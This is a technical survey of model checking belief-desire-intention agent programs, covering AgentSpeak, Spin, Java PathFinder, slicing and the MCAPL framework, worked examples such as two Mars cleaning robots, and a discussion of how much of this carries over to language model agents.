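# Verification of belief-desire-intention agent programs and what carries over to language model agents

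## BDI agents, language model agents and model checking

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, its goals (the "desires") and the plans it has adopted (the "intentions") as explicit data and acts on them. Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s for tasks with competing aims and changing surroundings, such as sequencing aircraft for landing or diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. BDI agents were an attractive subject for formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to establish how a system can behave, because a tool can read the reasons for each action from the program's memory. From 2003 on, researchers mainly at Liverpool, Durham and NASA's Ames Research Center applied one of these methods, model checking, to BDI programs, including some that control robots, aircraft and road vehicles. A model checker automatically explores every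 reachable state of a system and decides whether a stated property holds.

Much of the software now called an agent is a language model agent, a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next action and carries it out through tools, such as a command line or a web search. It may pursue a goal as persistently as a BDI agent does, but no programmer wrote the rules by which it chooses its actions. How much of the older verification work carries over depends on how the two designs differ and on what information about a system a model checker needs before it can prove anything.

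### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Intention, the least obvious of the three notions, came from philosophy. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) rejected the common view that an intention is just a combination of certain desires and beliefs. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options, and those plans coordinate their later actions in a way that desires alone do not. Intentions also have to be consistent with each other in a way that desires don't. Someone who knows there is time for only one can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both.

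Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the idea into a design for machines with limited computing time. Deliberation is slow, and the world may change while it runs, so the agent uses the plans it has already adopted to limit what it considers. For example, an agent that has decided to read a certain book today need only decide whether to get it from the library or the bookshop. A filter discards options that conflict with the plan, and an override mechanism reopens the plan when certain problems or opportunities turn up. The designer has to tune the override so that the agent reconsiders often enough to catch events that matter, but not so often that it saves no deliberation. The paper also separates the plans an agent has adopted from its plan library, which holds the recipes it knows about. In the BDI programs that researchers later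 verified, the programmer writes this library and it stays fixed.

In *BDI Agents*, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1995) reached the same three components from engineering, using the example of OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. A single reading can't cover the whole wind field, so the system has to store beliefs and update them. It also needs a record of its objectives. It needs to store intentions because neither classical decision theory nor an ordinary program suits an environment that changes about as fast as the system can compute. Classical decision theory would have the system recompute its choice whenever anything changes, while an ordinary program would run to the end regardless. The OASIS sequencing agent therefore chose a landing order and kept to it, even if the wind shifted, until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could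 no longer meet its assigned time.

In the practical version of the BDI architecture, beliefs are simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if" in them. "The agent believes it has money" means that the agent's belief store contains that entry. Describing a program this way does not imply that it has a mind.

### A plan and one reasoning cycle

In 1996 Rao condensed the design into a small programming language, AgentSpeak, whose best-known implementation is Jason. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a guard (the language's own word is "context") and a body. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the form with an agent that wants to eat. In AgentSpeak notation their plan looks like this:

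```
+!eat : has_money & not has_food
     <- !go_to_shop; buy_food; !go_home; eat; +eaten.
```

The trigger `+!eat` means that the agent has acquired a goal to eat. The guard, between the colon and the arrow, is the condition on beliefs and goals that must hold before the agent may use the plan. Here, `not has_food` holds whenever `has_food` is missing from the belief store. In the body, an exclamation mark sets a subgoal, for which the agent needs further plans, and a bare name is an action that another part of the system performs. The closing `+eaten` adds a belief whether or not the agent ate any food, because the programmer has assumed that the action works.

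Suppose the library holds two more plans for the same trigger: one for eating at a café, with the guard `has_money`, and one for eating what is in the cupboard, with the guard `has_food`. The agent repeats a reasoning cycle. It first receives a percept, a report from a sensor or another program, that there is money. It then updates its beliefs by adding `has_money` to the store. Next it looks for applicable plans. All three match the trigger, but only the guards of the shop plan and the café plan hold. Plan selection picks one of these; Jason takes whichever comes first in the program text unless the programmer supplies another rule. Finally the agent executes one step, here posting `go_to_shop` as a new goal, and the cycle begins again. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent also drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

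The agent checks a plan's guard only when it selects the plan. If a neighbour delivers food while the agent is on its way to the shop, the agent continues with the shopping plan unless the programmer has provided for that case. A reader of the program can predict this because every step of the cycle is ordinary code.

### The loop of a language model agent

The software developer Simon Willison defines a language model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes such a loop for the company's coding agent, Codex. Code first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, the working directory and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which generates text that is either a request to run a tool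 or a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

| Step | BDI agent | Language model agent | Performed there by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in news | Read percepts | Append the user's message or the tool's output to the prompt | Code |
| Keep state | Update the belief store | Keep the growing prompt | Code |
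| Find options | Match triggers and guards against beliefs | No separate step | Model |
| Select | Apply the selection rule | Generate a tool request or a final message | Model |
| Act | Execute one step of an intention | Check permissions, run the tool | Code |
| Stop | Drop goals achieved or impossible | End when the output requests no tool, or at a set limit | Model, or code at a limit |

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent software, uses the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and three fail. It then requests two files, an edit and a second test run, in which all the tests pass. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request. Code ran the tests and changed the file, but the model's output determined which calls were made. It also determined when the job was finished,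 since the basic loop doesn't check that the tests pass before it stops. The number of rounds is unlimited unless the developer sets a limit.

Some control remains in code. A developer can block a tool, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of a result. Such restrictions apply only where code enforces them. The Codex sandbox, for instance, covers the shell tool that Codex provides, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

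The designs differ in the middle rows of the table. A BDI agent's options and choice follow from a readable library and a readable store. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no proper equivalent of the operation that tells a knowledge base a new fact. A statement that a company has a new chief executive can influence the model's answers while it remains in the prompt, but it does not change the knowledge encoded in the model's weights. The prompt is therefore a record of what the model has received, and a poor substitute for a list of what it believes. Even that record can become unreadable. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item representing the earlier exchange.

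Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan, which resembles an intention in Bratman's sense of an adopted plan. The loop that Bolin describes has no step that compares later tool requests with the plan, so if the model follows the plan, that is a regularity in its behaviour and not a rule of the program.

### Model checking with three states

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Joseph Sifakis in France, founded model checking in the early 1980s. A model checker takes a graph of states and a property, and searches the graph for a violation of that property. For example, the hungry agent might have three states: `home`, where it is hungry; `shop`, where it is at the shop door; and `fed`, where it is home again and has eaten.

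```
home -> shop
shop -> shop    (the shop is shut, so the agent waits)
shop -> fed
fed  -> fed
```

Two arrows leave `shop`. This is a nondeterministic choice: the checker must follow both arrows, and neither has a probability attached.

The usual language for properties of runs is linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of Amir Pnueli's proposal to use temporal logic for programs that never terminate. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). A system satisfies an LTL property only if every run does. For the property F `eaten` ("the agent eventually eats"), the checker returns a counterexample, the run `home`, `shop`, `shop`, `shop` and so on forever, in which the shop never opens. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report in *Model Checking* that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

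F `eaten` is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. A safety property states that something bad never happens, as in G ¬`bad`. A finite run can refute a safety property, as the run `home`, `shop` refutes "the agent is never at the shop". No finite run can refute F `eaten`, because the shop might still open later, so a counterexample must contain a loop. Liveness results therefore tend to depend on assumptions about the world. F `eaten` holds if the verifier assumes that the shop does not keep the agent waiting for ever. The same distinction applies to the language model loop. If code caps the number of rounds, the tool calls stop whatever the model generates. Without a cap, the claim that the agent eventually stops calling tools is a liveness property that depends on what the model generates.

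The main practical obstacle is the number of states. A system of *n* components that run side by side, each with *m* states, can have *m*ⁿ states, because every combination may occur. Emerson gives about a million states as a size that plain enumeration can handle. Thirteen copies of the three-state agent exceed that, with 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations, and twenty copies have about 3.5 billion. Percepts add to the problem, since twenty yes-or-no reports can arrive in over a million combinations at every cycle. Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and much of the field's work has gone into containing it, mainly by abstraction, which removes detail that does not affect the property being checked.

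BDI agents are well suited to abstraction. Fisher and colleagues observe that such an agent rarely bases a decision on an exact sensor value, because lower layers of the system give it a yes-or-no value for whether a threshold has been reached. A language model agent receives free text, and any change in the wording of a tool's output produces a different prompt. Anyone who groups those prompts into a few abstract cases has to justify the claim that the model treats all the prompts in a group alike.

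### Checking a model and checking the program

In the traditional approach, the graph comes from a simplified model of the program, which someone writes in the checker's own language or a translator produces. The first Java PathFinder, which Havelund and Pressburger (1999) describe in *Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder*, translated Java programs into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. A proof about the translation applies to the program only if the translation is faithful.

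In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues at NASA Ames urged researchers to turn some of their attention from special modelling languages to actual programs. Program model checking runs the program itself along all its paths, which for Java requires a modified virtual machine that can back up and try another branch. This removes the gap between model and program. But programs contain more detail than models, and Havelund and Visser acknowledge in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that targeting source code may seem only to worsen the state explosion. The first verified AgentSpeak robots were checked with both kinds of tool, those for modelling languages and those for programs. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the tool behind most of the later cases, runs the agent program directly. With either kind of tool, there is no existing program for the world outside the agent,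 so the verifier has to write an environment model, a simplified program that stands for that world.

### Known deliberation, arbitrary world

Rao and Georgeff represented an agent's possible futures as a tree with "choice nodes", where the agent selects among its own options, and "chance nodes", where events in the environment determine what happens next. In BDI verification, the model checker applies the agent's plan library and selection rule at choice nodes and explores every branch at chance nodes. Fisher and colleagues recommend working this way, checking the agent in an unrestricted environment to prove a property of its decisions and adding engineers' knowledge of the physical world separately.

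The properties can then mention beliefs and intentions. Writing B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends", a typical requirement is

B(φ → F `bad`) → G ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ. This guarantee covers only the agent's choices, so an agent with a false belief can still cause an accident as long as it didn't knowingly choose the dangerous option. Fisher and colleagues defend the restriction by comparison with people, whose conduct counts as safe if they competently took the safest course on the information they had. The comparison seems fair, but safety still depends heavily on the accuracy of the agent's sensors.

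When a language model chooses the agent's actions, the checker has no selection rule to follow and no belief store in which to evaluate B. A verifier could treat the model's output as a nondeterministic choice among all possible tool requests. The checker could then still prove whatever the surrounding code enforces, such as that a blocked tool never runs. But it would also have to follow runs in which the model requests something absurd at every turn, and few of the properties people want from an agent hold on all such runs. To prove more, the verifier has to learn something about how the model chooses, or restrict its options. The older work proved its guarantees for agents with fixed deliberation in varying environments. It remains to be settled which of those guarantees still hold when the deliberation is unknown, and what proving each one would require.

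## Two cleaning robots: AgentSpeak translated for Spin and Java PathFinder

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues used a small example to show that existing model checkers can verify agent programs. Two robots clear garbage from a patch of Mars, represented as a five-by-five grid. Robot r1 searches the grid and brings garbage to r2, which stands at an incinerator and burns it. The group chose two model checkers, Spin and a later version of Java PathFinder (JPF), which executes compiled Java. Neither tool has built-in support for beliefs or plans, so the group translated the AgentSpeak programs into Java and into Promela, Spin's input language. They also translated statements about beliefs, desires and intentions into conditions that the checkers could evaluate.

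### The robots and their plans

When r1 finds garbage, it picks the piece up, carries it to r2, drops it, returns to the square where it found it and goes on searching from there. Its program has nine plans, p1 to p9. The plan that reacts to garbage, p2, looks like this:

```
+garbage(r1) : checking(slots)
     <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).
```

The fact `garbage(r1)` means there is garbage on the square where r1 stands, and r1 keeps the note `checking(slots)` in its belief store while it searches.

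| Plan | Trigger | Guard | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | r1 perceives a new position | Searching, no garbage here | Moves to the next square |
| p2 | r1 perceives garbage here | Searching | Interrupts the search, takes the garbage to r2, resumes |
| p3 | `+!stop(check)` | None | Stores the current position as `back`, deletes `checking(slots)` |
| p4 | `+!take(S,L)` | None | Makes sure of the item S, goes to L, drops it |
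| p5 | `+!ensure_pick(S)` | Garbage still here | Tries to pick it up, then posts `ensure_pick` again |
| p6 | `+!ensure_pick(S)` | None | Nothing |
| p7 | `+!continue(check)` | None | Goes to `back`, deletes that entry, restores `checking(slots)`, moves to the next square |
| p8 | `+!go(L)` | r1 is at L | Nothing |
| p9 | `+!go(L)` | None | Moves towards L, then posts `go(L)` again |

Robot r2 has a single plan: when it perceives garbage on its square, it burns it.

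r1 selects the first applicable plan in the program text, so its behavior depends on the order of the plans. Plan p6 has no guard, so it is applicable whenever p5 is. If the programmer had written p6 first, r1 would set off for r2 without picking anything up. The same would happen on some runs if the checker treated plan selection as a nondeterministic choice. This matters for a later version of the robot, in which a language model chooses the plan.

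The environment model leaves two things open. One or two pieces of garbage may lie anywhere on the grid, and the arm may fail to grip a piece, but never more than twice. The limit on failures is an assumption about the hardware. Without it, the arm could keep failing forever and r1 might never get past p5, so no claim that r1 eventually delivers garbage could hold. The environment changes only when a robot acts, and the percepts correctly report where the robots are and whether there is garbage beneath them.

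### A finite version of AgentSpeak

An ordinary AgentSpeak program can keep adding beliefs and goals indefinitely, so it may have infinitely many states. Bordini and colleagues restricted the language to a finite version, AgentSpeak(F). The arguments of a belief must be constants or variables, which rules out nested structures that a program could keep enlarging. For the Promela translation, the user also sets nine limits. Three apply to the program text and cap the number of arguments in a predicate, conditions in a guard and variables in a plan. The other six apply to the agent's memory as it runs and cap the number of beliefs it holds, beliefs with the same predicate, pending events, plan instances among its intentions, actions waiting for the environment and unread messages.

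If a limit is set too low, an assertion in the Promela code fails and the verification stops, so a verification that runs to the end also establishes that no agent exceeds its limits in the modelled environment. If the translated program silently discarded the surplus belief or intention instead, Spin might approve behaviour that the real agent would never show. Most of these limits are unnecessary in the Java version, where lists grow as needed, but the user still has to keep the lists from growing so much that the state space becomes too large to search.

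### The reasoning cycle in Promela and Java

The translator turns each agent into a Promela process, and Spin runs these processes side by side. Promela has no strings, so every name in the agent program becomes a number. Promela's channels normally carry messages between processes, but here they serve as lists. Each agent has one for its beliefs and others for its pending events, its incoming messages and the intentions that are ready to run. All agents share a channel of percepts and a channel of requested actions, which connect them to the environment, another process that the user writes by hand.

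The agent's process then repeats four steps:

1. It reads the first message in its mailbox, if there is one. The two cleaning robots send none.
2. It compares its beliefs with the percepts, adds what is new, removes what has gone, and records an event for each change.
3. It takes the oldest event and tries the plans in textual order. The first plan with a matching trigger and a true guard becomes an intended plan. If no plan applies, the event is lost.
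4. It executes one step of one intention, taking its intentions in turn. A step that posts a subgoal suspends the intention until a plan for the subgoal has finished.

Spin runs each of these steps without interruption. Between any two steps, the other robot or the environment may run, and Spin explores every such ordering. The check therefore covers all relative speeds of the robots. A user can replace the rules for choosing events and intentions, or for trusting messages, by editing the corresponding procedures.

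The Java translation follows the same design more directly. Plans and intentions are objects, and the plan library is a recognisable part of the program, whereas in Promela it becomes a long series of attempts to match each plan in turn. The Java translation could also be more widely useful, because JPF could in principle check an agent together with the ordinary Java code it calls.

*Model Checking Rational Agents* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) presents this approach as a way to verify agents without the usual gap between design and implementation. The approach removes the hand-written model of the agent, but the result holds for a robot running another AgentSpeak interpreter only if that interpreter behaves like the translated one. Agent Java PathFinder, which was later used to rerun this example, avoids the translation.

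### Beliefs, desires and intentions as tests on data

To check a claim such as "r1 intends to take the garbage to r2", the tool needs a test that it can apply to the agent's memory. An intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of partly executed plans, with the plan for the latest subgoal on top. A pending event consists of a trigger and the intention that produced it, if any. For an intention *i*, let agls(*i*) be the set of goals *g* for which some plan in the stack has the trigger `+!g`. The definitions are then:

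- **Bel φ** holds if φ is in the belief store.
- **Int φ** holds if φ is in agls(*i*) for some intention *i*, whether *i* is in the agent's set of intentions or suspended in a pending event.
- **Des φ** holds if there is a pending event with the trigger `+!φ`, or if Int φ holds.

Suppose r1 is executing p4 for the goal `take(garb,r2)` and posts the subgoal `ensure_pick(garb)`. Until r1 selects a plan for the subgoal, it desires `ensure_pick(garb)` but does not intend it. It still intends `take(garb,r2)`, although that intention is suspended. Once p5 is on the stack, r1 intends both. Plan p2, at the bottom of the same stack, adds no intended goal because its trigger is a percept, not a goal.

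Under these definitions, an agent desires everything it intends. Bordini and colleagues count it as believing the negation of any fact missing from its store, so it is never undecided. The specification language also includes bare facts such as `garbage(r2)`, which refer to the environment rather than to any agent's beliefs, and Does r1 *a*, which holds when r1 has requested *a* and the environment will execute it next.

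The three mental operators apply only to single facts and goals. The language therefore cannot express the requirement B(φ → F `bad`) → G ¬I φ, that an agent never intends what it believes will lead to something bad, because it places an implication and a temporal operator inside the belief. A programmer could approximate it by giving the agent an explicit belief that a certain option is dangerous. Restricting the operators this way makes every specification a formula of ordinary linear temporal logic, which both checkers can process. The language also omits the "next" operator X, because Spin does not translate it automatically.

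### Six specifications

Bordini and colleagues wrote six specifications for the robots. The incinerator stands at position (2,2).

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(Bel r1 `garbage(r1)` → F `garbage(r2)`) | Whenever r1 believes there is garbage on its square, there will be garbage on r2's square |
| 2 | G((`pos(r1,2,2)` ∧ Does r1 `drop(garb)`) → F Des r1 `go(back)`) | Whenever r1 drops garbage at the incinerator, it will desire to go back |
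| 3 | F(Int r1 `take(garb,r2)` ∧ F Does r1 `drop(garb)`) | At some point r1 intends to take garbage to r2, and at that point or later it drops it |
| 4 | F(Int r1 `continue(check)` ∧ Bel r1 `checking(slots)`) | At some point r1 intends to resume the search and believes that it is searching |
| 5 | G(Des r1 `continue(check)` → F Does r1 `next(slot)`) | Whenever r1 desires to resume the search, it will move to a next square |
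| 6 | G(Does r1 `next(slot)` → (¬`pos(r1,2,2)` ∧ Bel r1 `checking(slots)`)) | r1 moves to a next square only when it is away from the incinerator and believes that it is searching |

Both checkers verified specifications 2 to 6. The two conditions in specification 4, that r1 is already searching and that it still needs to resume, overlap briefly near the end of p7, when r1 has restored the note `checking(slots)` but has not yet taken the plan's last step. The proof therefore confirms that on every run r1 completes at least one delivery and returns to where it left off.

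Specification 6 is a safety property, and the other five are liveness properties. Specifications 3 and 4 require r1 to deliver a piece of garbage on every run, so they depend on the limit on the arm's failures. None of the six states that all the garbage eventually burns, which is the robots' purpose.

Mermet, Saval and colleagues (2006), in *GDTs and proofs for Robots on Mars*, proved something closer to that. They designed their own version of r1 as a tree of about thirty goals and proved by hand that it leaves every square except r2's clean. Their proof covers a rectangular grid of any size, while the model checkers' result covers 25 squares. To handle the arm, Spin and JPF try out the runs with one, two and three attempts. The hand proof instead uses the quantity 3 minus the number of attempts so far, which falls with each attempt and cannot drop below zero, so the attempts must end.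 But the proof needed a separate argument for each goal in the tree, and it applies to their design, not to the AgentSpeak program.

### Why the first specification is false

Specification 1 seemed right to the group. If r1 believes it has found garbage, it should take the garbage to r2, so there should eventually be garbage on r2's square. The formula fails when r1 delivers the last piece on the grid:

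| Event | Garbage on r2's square | r1 believes `garbage(r1)` | Implication in specification 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 drops the last piece | Yes | No | True |
| r1 updates its beliefs | Yes | Yes | True |
| r2 burns the piece | No | Yes | False |
| r1 updates its beliefs again | No | No | True |

After the drop, r1 is standing on r2's square. When it next looks, it perceives the piece it just delivered and adds `garbage(r1)` to its beliefs. The implication still holds because there is garbage on r2's square at that moment. Then r2 burns the piece before r1 updates its beliefs again. Now r1 still believes the garbage is there, and because this was the last piece, there will never again be any on r2's square. The formula has to hold in every state, so this state is enough to refute it.

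The garbage has burned as intended, and r1 will correct its belief on its next cycle. The error is in the specification, which does not account for the delay between a change in the world and the change in the agent's beliefs. Restricting the formula to times when r1 is away from the incinerator does not seem to fix this. If r2 is slow, r1 may see the piece it has delivered and step off the square. If r2 then burns the piece before r1 looks again, r1 will be away from the incinerator with the same false belief. A specification about beliefs therefore needs care even when, as in this model, percepts are always accurate.

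### Errors in the program

Verification also exposed ordinary programming errors. In an earlier version, p2 had no guard, so r1 reacted to garbage even while carrying a piece to r2 or on its way back. If its route crossed another dirty square, it would begin a second delivery before finishing the first, and p3 would store a second position under the name `back`. The guard `checking(slots)` prevents this, because p3 deletes that note before the first delivery starts. The error appears only when one piece of garbage lies between another piece and the incinerator. A programmer testing a few layouts could easily miss it, but the model checker covered every layout.

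An earlier error was in the action `next(slot)`, which moves r1 to the next square of its search. The first version did not skip r2's square, where the incinerator is, and r1 behaved inconsistently when its search passed the incinerator. The corrected version skips that square. The environment carries out the robots' actions, so this correction is in the environment model, not in r1's plans. The proof that r1 never continues its search from the incinerator therefore applies to a physical robot only if its movement software also skips the square.

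### The cost of one check

Bordini and colleagues reported the resources each checker used on specification 4. They also timed a version in which the garbage is always at (1,1) and (3,3).

| Garbage | Checker | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any position | Spin | 333,413 | 211 MB | 66 seconds |
| Any position | JPF | 236,946 | 367 MB | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Fixed | Spin | Not given | Not given | 5 seconds |
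| Fixed | JPF | Not given | Not given | 77 seconds |

JPF took about a thousand times as long as Spin, although it visited fewer states. Spin visited roughly 5,000 states a second and JPF three or four. The group attribute this mainly to JPF working on Java bytecode, the low-level instructions of a compiled program, while Spin works on an abstract model. To move an agent from one state to the next, JPF has to execute all the Java code that matches plans and maintains lists.

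That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant slowdown per state would have produced a similar ratio in both settings, and with the garbage in fixed positions JPF took only about 15 times as long as Spin. Bordini and colleagues concede that JPF appears to scale less well, but point out that they used an old version. They were also building some of the translated classes into JPF, which made checking at least ten times faster in early experiments. A tenfold speedup would cut the 19 hours to just under two, which is still about a hundred times as long as Spin took.

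Fixing the garbage in place made JPF's check nearly 900 times faster, but it excluded the layouts that make verification worthwhile. A robot walking directly from (1,1) to an incinerator at (2,2) never crosses (3,3), and the same is true the other way round, so the faster check could not have exposed the missing guard in p2.

### Property-based slicing

Another way to reduce the computation needed for verification is to remove the parts of the program that don't affect the property being checked. *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, adapts program slicing, a debugging technique, to AgentSpeak. The algorithm works on the agent program before translation and has three stages.

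It first builds a graph with nodes for the trigger, guard and steps of every plan, and edges that show which nodes can affect which others. For example, a step that posts a subgoal leads to the plans for that subgoal, and an action leads to the facts it changes in the environment. The user has to supply the effects of actions as a list of rules.

The algorithm then finds the nodes that could make each operator in the property true. For Bel *b* these are the steps and environmental changes that add or delete *b*. For Des *g* they are the steps that post *g* as a subgoal, for Int *g* the triggers of plans for *g*, and for Does *a* the steps that request *a*. The algorithm marks every plan with a path to one of these nodes and deletes the rest. If a property contains only the desire for *g*, the slice may omit every plan for achieving *g*, because an agent can desire a goal it has no plan for.

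Leaving out behaviour is normally risky in verification because the missing runs may contain an error. Bordini and colleagues sketch a proof that the sliced program satisfies the property exactly when the original does, provided the graph of influences is correct.

They tried the method on a program with 25 plans for a Mars rover, inspired by an incident with NASA's Sojourner. On its 22nd day on Mars, Sojourner positioned itself wrongly at a rock, its spectrometer collected no useful data, and it could not visit the rock again. One specification requires that whenever the rover places its spectrometer arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned. A rover with a mistaken belief about its position would satisfy this and still fail to collect useful data. Slicing removed four plans for transmitting data to Earth, which become relevant only after the measurement. This reduced Spin's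 running time by 25.6% and its memory use by 33%.

The other specification requires that once the rover intends to transmit its remaining data, it will eventually have no unsent data. Here slicing removed only the plan for reacting to ordinary rocks that come into view, and saved about 26% of the time and 21% of the memory. Removing this one plan saves so much because a new rock may appear at any moment during the transmission. Each appearance starts a second intention, and the checker has to explore every way the two can interleave.

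Spin's own slicing did not reduce the work of checking these programs. Bordini and colleagues explain that a general-purpose slicer cannot detect which parts could be removed based on the meaning of "believes", "desires" and "intends". After translation, every plan is ordinary code that operates on the same few channels.

A saving of a quarter helps, but it is small compared with the state explosion it has to offset. Later results were mixed. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, cite a 61% cut in running time for one property in the 2009 journal version of the work, but report that the group had done the slicing by hand and had not defined the graph precisely. Winikoff and his colleagues implemented the analysis for Gwendolen, a BDI language built for model checking, and applied it to a nine-plan cruise control program. The original algorithm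 reduced the checking time from 12.4 to 5.1 seconds, but it appeared to delete plans the program needed to run properly. It did not account for how Gwendolen handles failed plans, so the earlier proof sketch does not apply to Gwendolen.

Winikoff and colleagues' new method takes into account the order of steps and the handling of failures, and it can remove single steps from a plan. For cruise control it kept six plans where the old method kept three, and the check took 5.3 seconds. They explain why each deletion should be harmless but leave a formal proof to future work. Both methods kept 24 of the 35 plans in a program for controlling satellites. The old slice did not change the running time, but the new one cut it from 38 minutes to 27 and cut the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670.

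## Contract nets and auctions: Agent Java PathFinder and the MCAPL framework

The translators for the cleaning robots worked only for AgentSpeak. By the mid-2000s there were at least half a dozen other BDI languages, such as 3APL, Jadex and GOAL. Checking a program in one of them meant working out afresh how to represent its beliefs, goals and intentions in Spin or Java PathFinder (JPF). *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) calls this work tedious and error-prone, and the resulting models very difficult to understand. Researchers at Liverpool and Durham therefore planned a 30-month project, starting in September 2006, to do the common part of the work once. The project and its software are both called MCAPL, for Model Checking Agent Programming Languages.

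Many agent languages already had interpreters written in Java, and JPF checks Java programs, but *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) gives two reasons not to run an existing interpreter inside JPF. First, JPF would have access only to Java objects, with no indication of which ones represent beliefs or goals. Second, ordinary interpreters contain a lot of code unrelated to the agent's decisions, such as parsing code, and checking all of it would take too much time and memory.

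The group still ran the interpreter inside the checker, but wrote new interpreters using the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, plans, intentions and reasoning rules. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a version of Java PathFinder with a property language for agents, runs the AIL agents along all their execution paths.

The first version of AIL prescribed one set of reasoning rules, which did not fit the reasoning cycles of some languages. The later version provides basic operations and ready-made rules, which a programmer assembles into the reasoning cycle of a particular language. Dennis and her colleagues needed about a week to write an interpreter for SAAPL, a simple BDI language, and about two weeks for GOAL. They also verified a system in which agents written in GOAL, SAAPL and Gwendolen worked together, which a translator for a single language could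 not have handled.

### An intention to clean a room

The state of an AIL agent has ten components: its name, its belief base, a set of if-then rules for drawing conclusions from beliefs, its plan library, the intention it is working on, its other intentions, the currently applicable plans, an inbox, an outbox, and the current stage of the reasoning cycle. A multi-agent system consists of several such states and an environment. AIL defines how agents obtain percepts from the environment and act on it, but the user must write the environment model in Java.

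The intention is the most complex of these components. It is a stack of rows, and every row contains a deed, which is something the agent still has to do: an action, a change of belief or a commitment to a new goal. The row also contains the event that gave rise to the deed, a guard that must hold before the agent carries it out, and a unifier, which records the values of the variables. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has acquired the goal to clean:

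| Event | Guard | Deed | Unifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!clean` | `dirty(Room)` | `+!goto(Room)` | `Room = room1` |
| `+!clean` | None | `+!vacuum(Room)` | `Room = room1` |

The agent works from the top down. If it believes that `room1` is dirty, it commits to going there, and AIL puts a new row on top of the stack with the event `+!goto(Room)` and the deed ε, which means "no plan yet". Suppose the library contains a plan for this event that applies when the agent is on the ground floor and the room is upstairs. The body of the plan is to go to the stairs and then to the room. AIL drops the ε row and puts the body in its place:

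| Event | Guard | Deed | Unifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!goto(Room)` | On the ground floor, room upstairs | `+!goto(stairs)` | `Room = room1` |
| `+!goto(Room)` | None | `+!goto(Room)` | `Room = room1` |
| `+!clean` | `dirty(Room)` | `+!goto(Room)` | `Room = room1` |
| `+!clean` | None | `+!vacuum(Room)` | `Room = room1` |

The event column also records all of the agent's goals as events of the form `+!g`, so AIL doesn't keep a separate list of them.

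An applicable plan is a tuple ⟨event, guards, deeds, unifier, *n*⟩, where *n* is the number of rows to drop before adding the new ones. In the example with the stairs, *n* is 1. A plan can also replace deeds already on the stack. For example, if the agent is about to go to `room1` and vacuum it but does not believe the room is dirty, a plan with *n* = 2 can remove both rows and substitute the goal of finding a dirty room. Continuing the current intention also counts as an applicable plan.

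The function S_plan chooses among these options. By default it takes the first in the list, and a similar function, S_int, takes the first intention in a queue. The programmer of a language or an application can override either function. Both are ordinary Java methods, so AJPF executes them along with the rest of the interpreter. If a programmer replaced S_plan with a call to a language model, AJPF would have no code to execute where the agent makes its choice.

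### The Gwendolen language

Most of the group's examples are in Gwendolen, a language Louise Dennis and Berndt Farwer developed to test AIL and to give its data structures a default meaning. Their paper *Gwendolen* describes the language as "not intended for use as an actual programming language", but most later verification work on aircraft and road vehicles used it.

A Gwendolen agent repeats six stages:

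1. It selects an intention.
2. It generates the applicable plans.
3. It selects one of them.
4. It carries out the top deed of the intention.
5. It takes in percepts.
6. It reads its messages.

The language has two kinds of goal. A perform goal is a sequence of deeds, and the agent drops it when the sequence is complete. An achievement goal describes something the agent wants to believe. After running a plan for an achievement goal, the agent tests whether it now has that belief, and if not, it looks for a plan again. By contrast, the AgentSpeak agent that went shopping for food recorded, without any such test, that it had eaten. If a Gwendolen agent finds no plan for a goal, it posts an event reporting the problem, which the programmer can write a plan to handle, for example by dropping the goal.

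Each percept starts a new intention to add or remove a belief instead of changing the belief base directly, so the programmer can write plans that take the reliability of a source into account. Because of this extra step, the agent may need another cycle before it believes what it has perceived, and specifications have to allow for that delay, as they did with the cleaning robots.

### One check per reasoning cycle

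AJPF alternates between running one reasoning cycle of an agent and checking the property. It first negates the property and translates the result into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs on which the original property fails. As Bordini, Dennis and colleagues describe in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, AJPF then tracks the set of states the automaton could be in and updates this set whenever any agent finishes a cycle. If the set becomes empty, no continuation of the run can violate the property, and AJPF abandons that path. If the run enters a loop of accepting states, AJPF reports a violation.

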